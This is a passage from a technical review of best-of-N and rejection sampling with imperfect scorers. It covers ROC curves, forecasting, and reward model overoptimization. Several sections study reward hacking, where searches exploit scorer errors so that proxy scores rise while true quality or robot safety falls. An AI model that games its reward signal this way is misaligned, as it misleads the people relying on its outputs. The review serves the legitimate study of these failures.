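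Many scorers use only a few grades, such as whole numbers from 0 to 10, so many candidates tie for the highest. Iyengar proves that as N grows, best-of-N accuracy then approaches the fraction of top-graded candidates that are correct. If a judge gives 10 out of 10 to two correct candidates for every wrong one, a larger batch cannot raise accuracy above two thirds.

### Why the area under the curve says little about large N

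With two candidates, best-of-N goes wrong only if both are wrong or if the scorer ranks a wrong one above a correct one. Its accuracy therefore depends only on p and the area A under the curve:

best-of-2 accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p)A

With p = 0.1 and an area of 0.925, best-of-2 is right 17.7% of the time, up from 10% for a single attempt. Every scorer with that area gives the same result at N = 2, but the results can differ widely at larger N. The table compares three accept-or-reject scorers with the same area and p. When a scorer accepts nothing in a batch, the pipeline submits one of the rejected candidates at random.

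| T | F | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The first scorer does far better than the third in a long search because it never accepts a wrong candidate, even though it rejects 15% of correct ones and the third rejects none.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing the highest-scoring correct candidate with the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy if a correct candidate outscores a wrong one more than half the time. At large N, only the extreme upper ends of the two score distributions matter, so accuracy can rise at first and eventually fall, or the reverse.

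They work through the case where the scores of correct and wrong candidates follow bell curves. If the curves have the same spread and correct candidates have a slightly higher average, accuracy approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows. This holds even for a scorer with an area under the ROC curve of 0.51, although it might need an impractical number of candidates. If the spreads differ, the highest scores in a large enough sample come from the group with the wider spread, whatever the averages. Even when accuracy approaches 100%, the remaining error falls much more slowly than it would with a perfect scorer, where it falls exponentially.

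In practice, a scorer that ranks well overall often ranks well at the top too. *Whether or Where?* tested learned reward models on real sets of candidates from several subjects and found that failures at the top of the score range were rare and occurred only in code generation. A statistic designed to measure accuracy at the top predicted where a limit on N would help about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did. The area under the ROC curve is therefore a reasonable first guide for choosing a scorer, but it cannot show how accurate a search will be.

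The area also depends on whether researchers measure it across all bugs or within each bug. In Iyengar's data, the model that rated SWE-bench Verified patches had an area of 0.79 with the patches for all bugs pooled, but 0.75 among patches for the same bug. The model gave higher scores to patches for easier bugs, which raises the pooled figure but does not help to choose between two patches for the same bug.

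### Why rejection sampling does better at the same average cost

An ROC curve is concave if its slope never increases from left to right. This means that a higher-scoring candidate is at least as likely to be correct as a lower-scoring one. Dorner and colleagues prove that, if the curve is concave, neither best-of-N nor rejection sampling loses accuracy as the number of draws grows, and rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N at the same average number of draws.

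The running example has a concave curve, and the difference is large:

| Average number of draws | Rejection sampling | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

To keep its average at two or five draws, rejection sampling also accepts a random share of the candidates that the scorer rejects. It reaches the ceiling at an average of 7.4 draws and gains nothing from more, while best-of-N needs about 50 draws to get equally close.

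Best-of-N wastes draws when a good candidate appears early, and it has to return a poor one when the whole batch is poor. Rejection sampling stops when a good candidate appears and otherwise keeps drawing.

In the proof, a candidate wins best-of-N if it outscores the other N − 1, so its score must in effect pass a threshold that changes from run to run. On average, that threshold rejects a share (N − 1)/N of all candidates, the same share as the fixed threshold at which rejection sampling takes N draws on average. When the ROC curve is concave, a more lenient threshold admits more extra wrong candidates than an equally stricter one keeps out, so the varying threshold produces more wrong submissions than the fixed one.

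Rejection sampling has practical drawbacks, which may be why it is less common than best-of-N. A developer can control only the average number of draws, and about 1% of runs in the example take more than 32. To choose a threshold that gives a particular average, the developer has to know how the scores are distributed on that problem. Drawing candidates one after another is also slower than drawing a batch in parallel.

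Rejection sampling's advantage comes from stopping early, so it disappears if the pipeline has already drawn a fixed batch. Submitting the highest-scoring candidate is then usually better than submitting a random one that passed a threshold. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that when there were at least two patches, the highest-scoring patch was correct more often than a random accepted patch at every threshold tested.

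### Testing the formulas on GSM8K and MATH-500

Dorner and colleagues tested the formulas using small models from the Qwen3 and Llama families as generators and models from the same families as scorers. A scorer reasoned through each answer and then graded it from 0 to 10. In many tests, the researchers averaged five such grades to get a finer score.

They first studied a few GSM8K questions, most of them chosen because Qwen3-1.7B had answered them incorrectly in an initial run. For each question, they collected 1,000 responses, estimated each scorer's ROC curve and used it to predict the accuracy of both methods. They then simulated the methods by resampling from the same 1,000 responses.

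The predictions closely matched the simulations. On one question, best-of-N accuracy was almost the same across scorers with up to three candidates, but differed with more. On another, rejection sampling was consistently more accurate than best-of-N at the same average compute, even though one scorer's ROC curve was not fully concave. The predictions and simulations used the same responses, so their agreement is good evidence that the formulas describe the two methods, but it does not show that a developer could forecast results on new data.

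The team then ran both methods on all the GSM8K and MATH-500 test questions, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and two larger Qwen3 models as scorers. They stopped rejection sampling after 25 draws and counted the problem as wrong if the scorer had accepted none of them. Rejection sampling was again more accurate at the same average compute, and the gap between the methods closed as the number of draws grew. On GSM8K, the two scorers performed equally well with few draws but differed clearly with more.

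The proof covers one problem at a time, so it does not fully explain the results on whole benchmarks. With one threshold for every question, rejection sampling usually stops quickly on easy questions and takes more draws on hard ones, while best-of-N uses the same number on each. Some of rejection sampling's advantage may have come from this difference.

### When the output must stay close to the generator

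Choosing among candidates changes the distribution of answers that a pipeline submits. In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) study the effects of limiting this change. They call the limit "coverage", but it is unrelated to pass@N, so the clearer term "departure limit" is used here.

To measure the departure, they divide the probability that the pipeline submits an answer by the probability that the generator produces it, and average this ratio over the submitted answers. A value of 1 means that the two distributions are the same. A pipeline that submitted only correct answers, in the generator's own proportions, would have a value of 1/p, or 10 when p is 0.1. If the departure limit is β, the highest accuracy that any method can reach is

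p + √(p(1 − p)(β − 1))

up to a maximum of 1. An imperfect scorer gets less than this. Mukherjee and colleagues borrow the idea of optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost, to calculate the shortfall:

shortfall = (highest permitted accuracy − p) × (1 − αJ)

J is Youden's index, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and α depends on p, β and how often the scorer accepts candidates. The next table applies the formula to the running example and to a stricter scorer that accepts 50% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones.

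| Departure limit β | Highest permitted accuracy | Running example | Stricter scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

At first the shortfall grows as the limit loosens, because the highest permitted accuracy rises faster than the accuracy achieved with an imperfect scorer. Mukherjee and colleagues call this the transport regime. Once the limit is loose enough, the shortfall is constant and accuracy equals the precision ceiling, which is the saturation regime. Between these regimes, accuracy with a strict scorer can keep rising after the highest permitted accuracy has reached 1. The stricter scorer's shortfall shrinks in this way from 0.34 to 0.15 as the limit rises from 10 to about 17. The better choice therefore changes from the more lenient scorer to the stricter one as the limit loosens.

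Ordinary rejection sampling breaks a tight limit because it submits only accepted candidates. In the running example, its departure is 7.4, the same as its average number of draws. Mukherjee and colleagues propose a version that sometimes submits a candidate the scorer rejected, just often enough to stay within the limit. With a limit of 2, this version would take about 3.5 draws on average. The method requires the scorer's acceptance rate, which a developer would have to estimate in practice.

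Best-of-N can stay within a tight departure limit only with a small batch. With p = 0.1, a perfect scorer and a limit of 2, the batch can have at most four candidates. The paper concludes that methods based on rejection sampling suit tight limits and that best-of-N suits loose ones. This is compatible with the result of Dorner and colleagues, who compare the methods at equal average compute and set no departure limit.

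Experiments with Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-14B matched the prediction. The larger model had a smaller remaining shortfall, mainly because it was right more often to begin with. Dorner and colleagues link the same ceiling to training by proving that reinforcement learning on a thresholded score approaches the output of rejection sampling as the penalty for departing from the original model goes to zero.

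### Why small trials cannot predict large searches

Small searches depend mainly on how the scorer ranks typical candidates, and large ones on how it ranks the few with the highest scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that a steady rise in accuracy from, say, one candidate to ten is not enough on its own to predict that accuracy will keep rising as more are sampled.

A developer who knows the exact accuracy of rejection sampling at every average amount of compute up to some limit still can't tell whether accuracy will eventually fall to zero or rise to 100% beyond it. A concave ROC curve rules out a fall, but accuracy that is still rising at the limit could level off there or continue to 100%. For best-of-N, the proof constructs scorers that match the observed results as closely as desired but then lead to accuracy of either zero or 100%.

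The construction changes only a tiny part of the curve near the origin. Suppose p = 0.1 and 0.1% of wrong candidates score higher than every correct one. For any N up to 10, best-of-N accuracy differs by less than one percentage point from that of a scorer that ranks those candidates normally. But a batch of 1,000 has a 59% chance of containing at least one of these wrong candidates, in which case the pipeline submits a wrong answer. If instead a small share of correct candidates outscores every wrong one, accuracy approaches 100% as N grows.

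These proofs show what is possible rather than what is typical, and they assume that the developer knows only the accuracy at small N. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses more information, taken from a small pilot in which the developer knows which candidates are correct and how the scorer graded them. It estimates how problem difficulty and the scorer's errors vary across problems, then puts those estimates into the success formula. Iyengar compared SPLIT's forecasts with those of a power law fitted to the pilot's results. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

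| What the method forecast | Largest N | SPLIT | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and CodeContests, simulated accept-or-reject scorer | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, model's score with a threshold | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| HumanEval, original tests | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| MATH and CodeContests, coverage only | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, model's highest score | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

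SPLIT's advantage over the power law was largest with the simulated scorer and the SWE-bench thresholds. In the simulation, the scorer's false acceptances capped the success rate, but the power law predicted continued growth. SPLIT's advantage was small with real tests, and the power law was slightly better at forecasting coverage, which does not depend on the scorer.

SPLIT did worse than the power law at forecasting best-of-N on SWE-bench Verified, even though the largest batch had only 16 patches. The ROC curve suggests why best-of-N with a graded scorer is harder to forecast than selection with an accept-or-reject scorer. Every labelled candidate helps to estimate the accept-or-reject scorer's slope at the origin, t/f, while the graded scorer's slope there depends on the highest scores, which a small pilot rarely contains. SPLIT's forecasts were very sensitive to its assumptions about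 those scores. Replacing the observed upper end of the distribution with a bell curve turned an overestimate of 5 points into an underestimate of 7.

A larger pilot helps only if its candidates resemble the ones the pipeline will later produce. Iyengar tested this by forecasting coverage on SWE-bench Verified, treating each of 175 AI systems as one attempt. When a small pilot contained only the oldest systems, every forecasting method badly underestimated coverage because the later systems were much stronger.

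## Why drawing more candidates can make the chosen answer worse

As best-of-N draws more candidates, its accuracy can keep rising, level off or fall, depending on how often the highest-scoring candidates are correct. Suppose a generator is right on about 10% of attempts. A scorer gives its lowest grade to 90% of the candidates, and 5% of those are correct. It gives its middle grade to 9%, and 60% of those are correct. The remaining 1% get the top grade. The table shows how often the chosen answer is correct for three versions of this scorer, which differ only in how many top-graded candidates are correct.

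| Candidates drawn | All top grades correct | 60% of top grades correct | 5% of top grades correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 41 | 36 |
| 25 | 65 | 56 | 44 |
| 100 | 85 | 60 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 5 |

With 25 candidates, the third scorer more than quadruples the success rate. But with 1,000, the batch almost always contains a top-graded candidate, and the success rate is half what it would be if the pipeline submitted its first attempt.

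When every answer is either right or wrong, drawing more candidates cannot lower best-of-N's accuracy on a problem whose ROC curve is concave. If accuracy does fall, then on some problems wrong answers are more common among the very highest scores than among slightly lower ones. *Whether or Where?* proves a more general rule that also covers answers of varying quality. As N grows, the quality of the chosen answer cannot switch between rising and falling more times than average quality does as the score increases. An extra candidate replaces the current choice only if it scores higher, so it can do harm only if the higher score goes with lower quality.

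### The first measured decline

An early case appears in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The researchers built both the generator and the scorer from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. They trained the generator on the 7,500 training problems for only two passes, because further training made its attempts less varied and reduced its coverage at 100 attempts. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer. They used these labels to train the scorer to estimate, after every token, the probability that a solution was correct.

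For each new problem, the pipeline drew 100 solutions and submitted the one with the highest score. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that made a single attempt. The smaller model's accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that beyond this point, the risk of finding wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly outweighed the benefit of a larger search.

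"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" gives other evidence that the scorer was not checking the reasoning closely. A large generator with a small scorer did much better than a small generator with a large scorer. The paper suggests this happened because the scorer often relied on coarse cues. The training labels also marked any solution with the right final answer as correct, even if its reasoning was wrong.

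The team got better results by letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the answer, which makes the result less dependent on a single score. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200.

### Gold and proxy reward models

Measuring a decline precisely requires many judgments of true quality, and human judgments are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers to everyday instructions. They then ran best-of-N with a proxy as the scorer and recorded the gold model's score for each chosen answer.

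As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer's proxy score kept rising, while its gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

They plotted the scores against a measure of how far best-of-N moves the submitted answers away from the generator's usual output. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, takes the probability that the pipeline submits an answer, divides it by the probability that the generator produces it, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the submitted answers. If no two candidates are identical or tied, the result depends only on N. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of a candidate that outscores a share u of the generator's output by N × u^(N − 1). The logarithm of this factor is log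 N + (N − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/N among the winners. Therefore

distance = log N − (N − 1)/N

with natural logarithms. The distance is 0 for a single attempt, about 3.6 at N = 100 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3 once N is large.

Writing d for the square root of this distance, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score followed a simple curve:

gain = d(α − βd)

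Here α and β are constants fitted to the results for each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, where the distance is four times as large. Because the distance grows with the logarithm of N, the decline can be very gradual. If the gain peaked at N = 100, then under the formula half of it would be lost by about N = 100,000 and all of it by about N = 5 million.

The researchers chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000, then tested it with up to 60,000 candidates, so the agreement extended beyond the data used to choose the formula. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and more training data also improved the gold scores. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger generator gained less from the search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

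The setup treats the gold model as right by definition, so it leaves out an important source of error in real reward models, which can also learn people's mistakes. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture, so their errors may have been more alike than those of a reward model and a human judge.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the distance formula is only an upper bound, though other researchers had used it as if it were exact. Suppose a generator has two equally likely outputs and the scorer prefers one. As N grows, best-of-N soon submits that output almost every time. The true distance never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, but the formula gives 3.6 at N = 100. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that a batch rarely contains duplicates, as with long written answers, but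 it can be far too high for answers of a few words.

### Why the largest errors matter most

A scorer can be quite inaccurate without ever causing a decline. Suppose true quality and score are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and that average quality rises in a straight line with the score. Let r be their correlation. M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, show that best-of-N then achieves a fraction r of the ideal gain at every N. Measured in standard deviations from the average,

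quality = r × score + √(1 − r²) × noise

where the noise is independent of the score. Best-of-N looks only at scores, so the winner's noise averages zero and its expected quality is r times the highest score. A perfect scorer would gain 1.54 standard deviations with 10 candidates and 2.51 with 100. A scorer with r = 0.5 would gain 0.77 and 1.25.

A scorer with a low correlation r needs many more candidates to match a perfect scorer. If the perfect scorer chooses among N candidates and N is large, the weaker scorer needs about N^(1/r²), which is N⁴ when r is 0.5. The formula overestimates the number needed in small searches. When the perfect scorer chooses among four candidates, a scorer with r = 0.5 needs about 31, rather than the 256 the formula gives.

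Correlation is a poor guide when the scores do not fit this model. In one of M and Karmakar's tests, a scorer with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of a perfect scorer's result at N = 4,096. In another, language-model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 74% at N = 32, because they ranked the best candidates well.

M and Karmakar also produced a clear decline with short programs made from six operations. Their scorer rated each program only by its length and by which operations and pairs of operations it contained. The quality of its choices peaked near N = 512. At N = 2,048, the chosen programs gave the right output on 10% of test inputs, compared with 83% when the pipeline ran the programs to choose among them. With a larger set of operations and the same kind of scorer, quality levelled off instead of declining.

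Which of these outcomes occurs can depend on how common very large errors are. Suppose an answer's score is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, plus a random error. A score of 10 then requires an error of 9 for a correct answer and 10 for a wrong one, so it is evidence that the answer is correct only to the extent that an error of 10 is rarer than an error of 9. The table gives the chance that an answer with a given score is correct under three error distributions, when p is 0.1.

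| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 45% | 47% |
| 2 | 33% | 45% | 27% |
| 5 | 91% | 45% | 16% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 45% | 13% |

The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace errors become e² (about 7.4) times rarer with each extra unit of size. The frequency of the heavy-tailed errors falls much more slowly, in proportion to 1/(1 + size)³. With normal errors, a very high score is strong evidence of a correct answer, so accuracy approaches 100% as N grows. With Laplace errors, accuracy levels off at 45%. With heavy-tailed errors, it rises at first and then falls back toward 10%, because an error of 10 is almost as common as an error of 9 and a very high score is almost no evidence of a correct answer.

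*Whether or Where?* proves that the same three outcomes occur whenever quality has an upper and a lower limit and the errors are independent of it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had already proved a similar result for answers whose score passes a threshold. If the errors have much heavier tails than quality, raising the threshold eventually brings the quality of the accepted answers back down to average. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted answers grows without limit.

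*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) argues that best-of-N avoids the most severe form of this problem. If the scores have heavy tails, a model in training can reach an arbitrarily high score while staying close to its original behavior. Under best-of-N, the expected score can grow only as a power of log N. This result does not cover the heaviest tails, such as those in the table, and a limit on the score does not guarantee that quality improves.

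Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two reward models. They used each model to score 30,000 random token strings, and used one of them, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores for the Llama texts closely followed a bell curve, which suggests that the errors also had light tails. This does not rule out a decline in quality, because the theorems assume that errors are independent of quality, which they acknowledge is probably false in practice.

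Scoring errors that depend on an answer's quality can cause a decline even when they are normally distributed. If the errors are largest for the worst answers, those answers get the highest scores in a big enough batch, and best-of-N does worse than a random choice. Gao and colleagues suspect that the decline they observed came from answers unlike those the proxy reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep favoring length well beyond the point where it helps.

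If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow separate bell curves, and the wrong answers have the lower average but the wider spread, accuracy rises and then falls. Yano and colleagues estimate that the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

N = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²))

This number is very sensitive to the spreads. Suppose the averages differ by 1 and the correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 candidates. With a standard deviation of 1.3 it comes at about 260, and with 1.2 it comes at about 270,000.

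### How common declines are with real reward models

*Whether or Where?* tested 13 reward models on five benchmarks, with 32 candidates per problem. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of candidates contained a higher share of correct answers than the full set. The other six combinations were all on MBPP+, the programming benchmark with extended tests. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with two candidates and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32. Three others did worse than a random choice from the start, and by 32 candidates they had lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points. One of those three was a Starling model with 7 billion parameters, the same size as the one whose scores had looked harmless to Kwa and colleagues.

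Limiting N helped where the scorer was bad and made little difference elsewhere. The researchers chose a limit using half of the problems and tested it on the other half. The limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.9 points across all 65.

Changing what the scorer sees can also make accuracy decline as more candidates are drawn. Tulu 3, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, showed no clear decline on MATH-500 when it saw both the question and the answer. When it saw only the answer, without the usual chat format, accuracy peaked at four candidates and was six points lower at 256. Hiding the question but keeping the chat format produced no clear decline, so the drop may have been partly due to the unfamiliar format.

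Yano and colleagues expect declines to be more common. They used six reward models to score 10,000 candidates for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out, which is the condition for an eventual decline. The two sets of results are compatible because a test with 32 candidates cannot detect a decline that begins at 5,000, and gains on most problems can hide losses on a few in a benchmark average.

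Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that needs no labelled answers. It fits two bell curves to the scores for one problem, assumes that the curve with the higher average represents the correct answers, and uses the crossover formula to decide when to stop. They tested it with the reward model that most often showed a decline in accuracy. The rule improved accuracy on the data sets with a decline but not on those where accuracy was rising steadily. It would fail with a scorer that gives wrong answers higher scores on average, because its assumption about the curves would be false.

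### When a small average error is not enough

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) worked out how safe it is to use a scorer with a small average error in a large search. They measure the scorer's error, ε², as the mean squared difference between score and true quality over the generator's candidates. They then compare a selection method with a target, which is any better distribution over answers that the developer would like to match.

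The comparison depends on how far the target is from the generator. Huang and colleagues measure this distance with the same average probability ratio that Mukherjee and colleagues use for their departure limit, taken over the target's answers. Huang and colleagues call it the coverage coefficient, C, but it is unrelated to pass@N.

No selection method can always come close to the target. For any method and any permitted value of C from 16 upward, Huang and colleagues construct a case where its average quality falls short of the target's by at least

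¼ × √(C × ε²)

If quality runs from 0 to 1, C is 16 and ε² is 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.1, because a small average error over the generator's candidates can hide large errors on rare ones. If the scorer's errors all fall on one candidate in 16, the mean squared error among those candidates is 0.16, so a typical error is 0.4. The target may favor exactly those candidates.

Best-of-N has a further problem, because N controls both how many good candidates it finds and how strongly it favors high scores. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove that its shortfall is at most about

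C/N + √(N × ε²)

As N grows, the batch is more likely to contain a good answer, which shrinks the first term, but also more likely to contain an overrated one, which increases the second. The two terms balance at a critical N proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), and the guarantee gets worse beyond that point.

Huang and colleagues also prove that this deterioration occurs with some scorers, by constructing cases where the shortfall is at least about √(N × ε²). A mean squared error of 0.0001 could come from overrating one candidate in 100 by 0.1, which would do little harm. It could also come from overrating one in 10,000 by 1, the full range of the scale. A search that draws 10 candidates would almost never include one of these overrated candidates, but a search that draws 10,000 would include at least one 63% of the time. The constructed cases are worst cases, and a typical scorer with the same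 average error may do much better.

Even with the best choice of N, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-N is roughly the cube root of C × ε², while the lower limit for all methods is proportional to the square root. If C × ε² is 0.001, these are 0.1 and 0.03, again leaving out constants. The gap disappears, and a well-chosen N is close to optimal, when the target never favors any one answer by much more than the average ratio. This condition holds when answers are either right or wrong and the target gives the correct ones in the same relative proportions as the generator.

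### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that separates the amount of computation from the strength of selection. N sets the first, and a new parameter, β, sets the second. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find a cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the candidates is exactly 1. This quantity is the candidate's weight, so candidates that score below the cutoff have a weight of zero.
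3. Calculate the highest weight that any candidate could have, M = (highest possible score − λ)/β.
4. Draw candidates again, one at a time, and accept each with probability weight/M. Submit the first one accepted.
5. If the algorithm accepts none of N candidates, draw one more and submit it whatever its score.

Suppose five candidates score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If β is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.6 and the top two candidates have weights of 3 and 2. Their relative chances of being chosen are therefore 60% and 40%, whereas best-of-N would always choose the highest-scoring candidate. If β is 0.3, the cutoff falls to about 0.23, so the third candidate can also be chosen, and the relative chances of the top three are about 44%, 38% and 18%.

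The method is pessimistic about high scores. It can make an answer at most about M times as likely as the generator does, so a rare, overrated answer has limited influence. A larger N makes the cutoff more accurate without making the selection more extreme. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β and enough candidates, the shortfall matches the lower limit up to a constant factor. For any fixed β, the guarantee still holds however large N becomes.

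They tested the algorithm on GSM8K with four reward models and 8,192 candidates per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single attempt when Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini model generated the candidates.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
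| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, the algorithm prevented the loss, but its gain even there was within the margin of error of about one point. With the two best reward models, the methods did about equally well. The comparison also favored the new algorithm, because the researchers used its best value of β but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N, even where a smaller N would have done better. A better reward model made far more difference than a better selection method.

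### A different definition of success

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, March 2026), a reply, proves that best-of-N is optimal if the developer chooses N well. Adam Block co-wrote both papers. Their theorems do not contradict each other, because they start from different assumptions.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
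| Measure of success | Average true quality | How often the chosen answer beats one from the generator |
| Scorer's error | Mean squared difference between score and quality | How often the scorer misorders two candidates |
| If all scores double | The error changes | The error stays the same |

Sriraman and Block argue that their assumptions are closer to practice for tasks such as conversation and creative writing, where developers usually train reward models on comparisons between answers and nobody observes a numerical true quality. Best-of-N also uses only the order of the scores, so a measure of error that changes when all the scores double suits it poorly. But their measure ignores how much better or worse an answer is, so a scorer that rarely misorders pairs can still cause a large loss in average quality if its few mistakes are serious.

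Best-of-N can still get worse with too many candidates under the new assumptions. Suppose a scorer ranks candidates perfectly, except that it puts the worst 0.5% at the top. It misorders only about 1% of pairs. With 10 candidates, best-of-N submits one of those worst answers 5% of the time, but with 1,000 it does so more than 99% of the time. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant of best-of-N that discourages submissions the generator was very unlikely to produce. They prove that its performance is optimal with the right settings and does not decline as N grows. They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do arbitrarily worse than their variant by this measure of success.

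The disagreement matters less for problems whose answers are either right or wrong, because both papers find that best-of-N works well on them if N is well chosen. In practice, it is hard to choose N for a new problem without knowing how the scorer rates the rarest candidates.

### Robot actions

A test with simulated robots shows how a scorer can make results worse on some tasks while improving them overall. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short action sequences. A physics simulator predicted the result of each over the next five steps, and the scorer graded that result for safety and progress. The robot carried out the sequence with the highest grade and then planned again.

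The researchers added errors to the scorer's simulator but not to the world where the robot acted. One version had random errors of about 10 centimeters in the predicted positions of objects. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too strongly or too weakly to commands. The robot attempted each of 60 test cases ten times under each condition. An attempt counted as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule.

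In the tasks that tested safety around people, the scorer with the overly responsive arm did well at first. Safe completion then fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and the share of attempts that broke a safety rule rose from 10% to 18%. But averaged over all 60 cases and the three kinds of error, safe completion rose from 43.8% at N = 1 to 47.0% at N = 75.

The decline in that group is weak evidence by itself. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so the drop is six fewer safe completions, and Khattar and colleagues highlighted this group because it showed a strong effect. They got better evidence by using the same saved situations and varying only how many candidates the scorer could choose from. They counted how often the scorer chose an action that it predicted to be safe but that broke a rule. With position errors, the count rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75.

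A larger search also lost most of its safety benefit when the scorers were faulty. Going from one candidate to 75 reduced the share of attempts that broke a rule from 10.3% to 4.5% with an accurate simulator, but only to 9.1% with the faulty scorers. Safe completion rose by 3.2 percentage points with the faulty scorers, about half of the 6.0 points gained with the accurate simulator.

It helped somewhat to choose less strictly. Instead of always taking the highest score, Khattar and colleagues chose at random among the 75 candidates, giving higher-scoring ones a better chance. At the best setting for each kind of error, safe completion rose from 47.8% to 52.2% with the overly responsive arm, from 48.7% to 53.0% with the unresponsive one and from 44.5% to 45.8% with position errors. The first two results are higher than the 49.8% reached by always taking the top score with the accurate simulator,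 so some of the improvement may be chance or may come from a weakness in the score itself, which covers only the next five steps.

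## Scoring unfinished solutions during tree search

Best-of-N and rejection sampling score only complete answers. Tree search also scores partial solutions, so that more of the generator's computation can go to the promising ones.

Scoring unfinished solutions can greatly reduce the number of steps a model has to generate. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) consider a solution with n steps, where the generator gets each step right half the time and can never recover from a wrong one. If n is 10, one complete attempt in 1,024 succeeds on average. A search that recognizes each wrong step and redoes it needs about two tries per step, or 20 steps in total. The saving depends on recognizing wrong steps, which is hard to do before the final answer is known.

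### Beam search over reasoning steps

Beam search is a simple and widely used form of tree search. It keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, called the beam width. With a width of 8 and 64 candidates per round, it works as follows:

1. The generator writes 64 possible first steps, each usually a line or a short paragraph.
2. The scorer grades all 64, and the search keeps the best eight.
3. The generator writes eight continuations of each, which gives 64 longer partial solutions.
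4. The search repeats the grading and extending until the eight solutions it keeps are complete.
5. A selection rule chooses one of the eight.

### What the score of a partial solution means

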